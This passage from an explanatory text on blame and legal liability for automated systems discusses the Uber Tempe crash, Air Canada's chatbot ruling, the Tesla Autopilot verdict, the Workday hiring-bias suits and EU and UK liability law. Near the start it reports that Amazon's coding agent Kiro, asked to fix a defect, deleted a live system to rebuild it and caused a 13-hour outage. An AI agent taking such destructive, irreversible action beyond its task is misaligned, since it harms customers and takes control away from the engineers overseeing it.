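Another risk is that the wrong person takes the blame when an automated system fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this the moral crumple zone, because a person who barely controlled the system may absorb the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One possible example is the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. A court later convicted her, though people disagree about how much she could have done.

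Medsker and Virmani apply the idea to an incident in December 2025. Amazon had assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a defect in a service that shows customers their cloud costs. The agent deleted the live system to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon blamed "user error", because an engineer had broader permissions than he should have. Medsker and Virmani reply that nobody could have stepped in once the agent had started.

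Amazon's explanation has some basis, since narrower permissions would have prevented the outage. But someone had also designed an agent that could treat deleting a live system as a repair, and Amazon's rule that two people must approve such changes did not cover agents. By Porter's method, the engineer would be one of several people with something to explain, and calling the incident a user error leaves out the others.

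In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control of it. Each driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

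Awad and colleagues studied cars in which a human and a machine shared control, so their finding doesn't necessarily contradict the survey in which judges assigned more responsibility to self-driving cars than to human drivers for the same conduct. Those judges were comparing a car that drove itself with a human driver. Perhaps people blame the machine when it acted alone and the human when one shared control. Blaming the human can be fair, because a person who could have prevented a death and didn't may deserve more blame than any machine. But it is unfair when the person had the formal power to step in and no realistic chance of using it.

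People may accept responsibility for a machine's actions even as they pay less attention to what it does. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study in which people who trusted a self-driving system more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over. Overall, the respondents still said they accepted responsibility when using such a car.

The hiring manager could easily create a crumple zone of her own. Suppose that after the complaint she has a junior recruiter confirm every rejection, at a rate of 400 an hour. The company can now say that a person approves each decision, and if another qualified applicant complains, it can blame the recruiter. He would deserve some of the blame if he had the time to read the application and the authority to reverse the rejection, but approved it carelessly. But he has only nine seconds for each applicant,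 so most of the blame belongs to the manager who set that pace.

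## Who pays or is punished in law?

A court can make a company pay for a harm even if nobody there was morally to blame. Suppose a courier firm runs self-driving vans, and one of them hits a cyclist at dusk. The law offers four main routes against the people and companies involved:

| Route | What someone has to prove | Why an opaque system makes this hard |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The firm owed the cyclist a duty of care and took less care than a reasonable firm would, and this caused her injury | She can't easily show what more testing would have found |
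| Product liability | The van was defective, and the defect caused her injury | The fault may lie in a neural network that even its maker can't read |
| Liability for employees and agents | Someone working for the firm wronged her in the course of that work | Perhaps no person did anything wrong that day |
| Criminal law | A person or company committed an offence, which for a death usually requires recklessness or gross carelessness | Perhaps nobody knew about the fault |

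A prosecutor brings a criminal case and has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The cyclist brings the other claims herself and only has to show that each point is more likely true than not.

Product liability is often strict, meaning that even a careful manufacturer pays for the harm a defect causes. In practice this can be close to negligence, because a court must first decide whether the van was defective, and it may do so by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

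The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs is hard to apply to software. If an employee driving a van carelessly hits a cyclist, the firm has to pay for his mistake. But a driverless van isn't a legal person and can't commit a wrong, so there may be no wrong for the firm to be liable for.

Evidence is a problem on every legal route. A human driver can testify about why he didn't brake, but for the van, the cyclist needs sensor logs, software versions and test results, which the firm and its suppliers hold. Artzt, a lawyer, and deVadoss, an AI researcher, point out in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that harm from AI agents tends to come from a combination of problems, such as poor data, overly broad permissions and ambiguous instructions, and rarely from one defective part. Each supplier can therefore blame another. They propose basing legal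 duties on an organisation's choice to let the system act without prior review.

### The driver and the company in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined a crash was imminent, its design ruled out emergency braking and left the operator to respond. Uber had also switched off the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

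The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause, but also called such distraction a typical effect of supervising automation and criticised Uber for not guarding against it. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car to one.

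In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). Her letter gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

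Uber settled the family's claim, but only Vasquez was punished. The NTSB's findings only partly support the view that she was a moral crumple zone, because she could probably have prevented the death. But her lawyer had a point when he said that, with one person alone in the car, it was "not a question of if but when".

The outcome also reflects what prosecutors can prove. A video of an operator looking down is simple evidence against one person, while a poor safety culture consists of many decisions by many people, none of which may be a crime. Federal law would also have barred the family from using the NTSB's report in a suit for damages.

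Fortune reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. At 45 miles per hour, a car covers about 80 metres in four seconds and can stop in about 50 with firm braking. If Uber was right, it was able to fix the weakness that killed Herzberg, but did so only after her death.

### Air Canada's chatbot

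In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to Air Canada's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the chatbot linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

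Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, without a lawyer. The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence. Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) sets out what Moffatt had to prove:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. It gave untrue, inaccurate or misleading information.
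3. It did so negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the information.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so he didn't need the law on employees and agents. The airline had to pay $812.02, including $650.88 for the difference in fares and the rest for interest and fees.

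Moffatt won without knowing how the chatbot worked, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about it. The error was clear because a page on the airline's website contradicted the chatbot. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. A rejected job applicant can't show an error this way, because no published page gives the correct decision on her application.

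The legal academic Steve Hedley cautioned colleagues, in a message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, that the case was a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The tribunal's decisions don't bind courts, but it is hard to see why a court would let a company escape responsibility for its website by automating part of it.

### A jury divides the fault for a Tesla crash

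On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was injured.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded 19.5 million dollars to Benavides' estate and 23.1 million to Angulo, plus 200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The 42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's 33% share of about 129 million. McGee had settled with the victims separately, so this judgment didn't require him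 to pay the rest. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had earlier rejected a settlement of 60 million dollars, about a quarter of what it now owes.

Florida courts use two tests for a defect. One is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The victims said the car should have had three features:

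- geofencing, which would have kept drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road
- a camera that checked whether the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

A supporter of waiting would have wanted precautions like these before Tesla sold the system. The victims could base their case on what the car lacked, so they didn't have to explain how Autopilot worked internally.

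The strongest argument for Tesla is about causation, because McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented such a crash. It adds that a car that braked for hazards outside its lane would sometimes stop for no reason and risk being hit from behind. It also says that the missing features were not widely available in 2019. This matters because Florida judges a product by the knowledge of its time, although a feature that was rare in 2019 could still have been feasible.

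The victims reply that Autopilot's name and marketing misled McGee about how safe it was, as Mike Curley reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). If so, Tesla was partly responsible for his inattention. The jury split the fault and put two-thirds of it on the driver, which is compatible with both arguments.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cut would reduce the total from about 243 million dollars to about 170 million. On November 9, 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, according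 to Curley (2026), *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

### Can a job applicant sue the software company?

Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's recruiting software, and that all of them rejected him. HR Dive reports that the rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that a program had made them. In 2023 he sued Workday itself, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

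American job discrimination law applies mainly to employers, employment agencies and their agents. Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because it didn't recruit candidates for employers. But she found that it could plausibly be the employers' agent, because they had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Victims usually use agency law to make an employer pay for what its agent did, but Mobley is using it to try to hold the agent itself liable.

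In June 2026 Lin let further claims against Workday go ahead under California law. Workday had argued that its liability had to depend on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed and held that an agent like Workday is directly liable for its own part in an employer's decisions (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

These rulings decide whom the applicants may sue, not whether the software discriminated, which Workday denies. The company told The Spokesman-Review that its tools assess only job qualifications and that its customers make and fully control the hiring decisions (*AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*).

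Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended it. Applicants can support a disparate impact claim with the program's results, even when they can't see how it works. Suppose it advances 30% of younger applicants and 20% of equally qualified older ones. One older applicant's rejection wouldn't prove disparate impact, since the program also rejects 70% of the younger ones. The difference in rates could easily be due to chance if each group had 50 applicants, but chance wouldn't be a believable explanation if each had 5,000.

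Applicants therefore need many cases to prove their claim, which is why the two sides are fighting over whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group age discrimination claim. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that, according to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's tools. When Workday objected that the group could be enormous, Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

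More than 15,000 people have joined that claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to refuse the applicants' request for a wider class action, which could cover millions. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a French translation of a Reuters report, says she will hold a hearing in March. Workday argues that applicants can't rely on common evidence because most of its customers have never used one of the three disputed features. If employers do use the software very differently, one fault is also less likely to shut applicants out everywhere.

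Discrimination law protects only certain groups. One of Mobley's co-plaintiffs alleges that hiring tools can treat medical leave as a sign of illness and reject people for it. If she proves this, disability law may help her. But the woman who spent two years caring for her father would have to show that rejecting people with career gaps harms a protected group, perhaps women. Claimants who are paid every four weeks would find it harder still, because no discrimination law protects people by pay cycle.

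### Laws that settle some of this in advance

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether a company sells it on a disc or as an online service. Member states must apply it to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim still has to prove a defect, a harm and a link between them, but if she presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

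The court will also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This "development risk" defence does not excuse every undiscovered weakness, because the test is what the available knowledge allowed, not what the manufacturer happened to know. If a known method of attack would have exposed the fault, as with KataGo, the defence should fail.

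The directive is also limited to death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. A patient whose sepsis went untreated because of a defective alarm could claim compensation. Discrimination and purely financial losses aren't covered, so a rejected job applicant couldn't claim, nor could a tenant whom the software refused benefits.

A second directive, on AI liability, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped them. It covered claims based on fault, including discrimination claims where national law allowed them. It would have let courts presume that a company's breach of its duties caused what the AI did, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. People with fault-based claims have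 to rely on each country's ordinary law.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or careless driving. They can lose that immunity by ignoring a request to take over. The company isn't prosecuted for those offences instead, but the regulator can fine it, order it to make changes or suspend its authorisation. Its managers can be prosecuted for hiding or falsifying safety information.

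The Act wouldn't have protected Vasquez, whose car was an unfinished prototype, or McGee, who had to supervise his. Under the Act, marketing a car as self-driving without authorisation is an offence, which addresses the complaint about Autopilot's marketing. The Act also says authorised cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver meets. The full scheme isn't in force yet. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the scheme from the second half of 2027.

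An earlier British law, from 2018, requires the insurer to compensate the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The cyclist hit at dusk would no longer have to find the defect, because that would fall to the insurer, which has more money and more experience of such disputes.

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, is much narrower. If someone sues a company that developed, modified or used an AI system, the company can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out an argument like the one Air Canada seemed to be making. But the victim still has to prove her claim, and the company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or shared the fault with someone else. The hiring manager, for example, could still argue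 that nobody would have expected the agent to penalise career gaps.

### Liability instead of a ban

Strict liability offers an alternative to keeping a system out of use until someone has found its weaknesses. The company may release it whenever it likes, but it pays for the harm. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has a hidden weakness that would do 30 million dollars' worth of harm. Another round of testing would cost 2 million and have a 50% chance of finding it. The testing would prevent an expected harm of

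0.5 × 0.2 × 30 million = 3 million dollars

A company that has to pay for all the harm will run the test, because the test saves more than it costs. Nobody has to order the test, and no regulator needs to know these numbers. Negligence law gives a weaker incentive, because the company pays only if a victim can show that a reasonable company would have run that test. This may be hard to show if no competitor runs it.

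Liability can also go too far. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says in its brief for Tesla that huge awards act as an "innovation tax" and will keep life-saving features off the market. A group of victims' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

Both effects are real, and which is stronger depends partly on how the law treats the alternative to AI. If the law requires compensation for a crash whether a self-driving car or a human driver caused it, the safer of the two will be cheaper to insure. But if courts award more money for the same injury when a machine caused it, as the judges in Woods's survey did, some people will keep driving themselves when a machine would be safer.

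The incentive also shrinks when a company expects to pay for only part of the harm. In the example, the company will skip the test if it expects to pay for less than two-thirds of the harm. Punitive damages can correct this in principle. If only one victim in three gets compensation, making the company pay that victim three times the harm restores the full incentive. By that reasoning, Tesla's total of 243 million dollars, including 42.6 million in compensation, would be about right if victims recovered roughly 18% of what Tesla owed them across all similar crashes, but nobody knows the real share.

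Money is also a poor substitute for preventing a death. Damages can support Benavides' family and lead to safer cars, but they can't compensate her.

### When nobody pays

Liability gives a company no reason to look for a weakness that its victims never discover. Mobley had to guess that a program had rejected him from the time of night the rejection arrived. Few people have sued over hiring software so far, and experts told Reuters that many applicants may not know employers use it, according to Boursorama. A defendant wrongly held in jail can't show that he would have come to court. Regular audits would help people like them more than the right to sue.

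Other victims know about the harm but would recover too little to justify going to court. Moffatt spent over a year pursuing about 800 dollars. If a company's software wrongly takes 100 dollars from each of 100,000 people, the total harm is 10 million dollars, but hardly any of them could find a lawyer to take such a small case. The usual solution is to sue as a group. The applicants suing Workday argue that individual suits are unrealistic because the case is so costly and complex (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). If Lin refuses to let them proceed together, many valid claims may be dropped along with any invalid ones.

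Public enforcement could fill some of this gap, but it depends on who is in office. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from disparate impact claims. Private applicants can still bring these claims, according to Maatman and his colleagues in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

A company may also be unable to pay. If the developer in the example has only 5 million dollars, that is the most it can lose, however great the harm. The test would then cost 2 million dollars and save the developer an expected 0.5 million (0.5 × 0.2 × 5 million), so the developer would rather take the risk. Small companies can therefore have more reason than large ones to release a dangerous system early. Requiring insurance, as Britain does for cars, partly solves this because an insurer liable for the full amount can demand the test or charge more without it. But insurers struggle to price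 a weakness that nobody has seen, and one fault in many copies of a system could produce thousands of claims at once.

Governments are the hardest to hold liable, and they run some of the systems that do the most harm. American states generally can't be sued for damages unless they have agreed to it. Grant Bauserman and others whose money Michigan had seized sued in 2015, but the state's Supreme Court didn't confirm until 2022 that they could seek damages for a violation of their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to pay $20 million.

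Even when a government pays compensation, the money comes from taxpayers, including the people it wronged, and the officials who chose the software usually lose nothing. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a welfare agency much less reason to test its software than it gives a car company. Preventing harm from public agencies' software has to depend mainly on rules that require testing before use and on someone outside the agency with the power to switch the software off.
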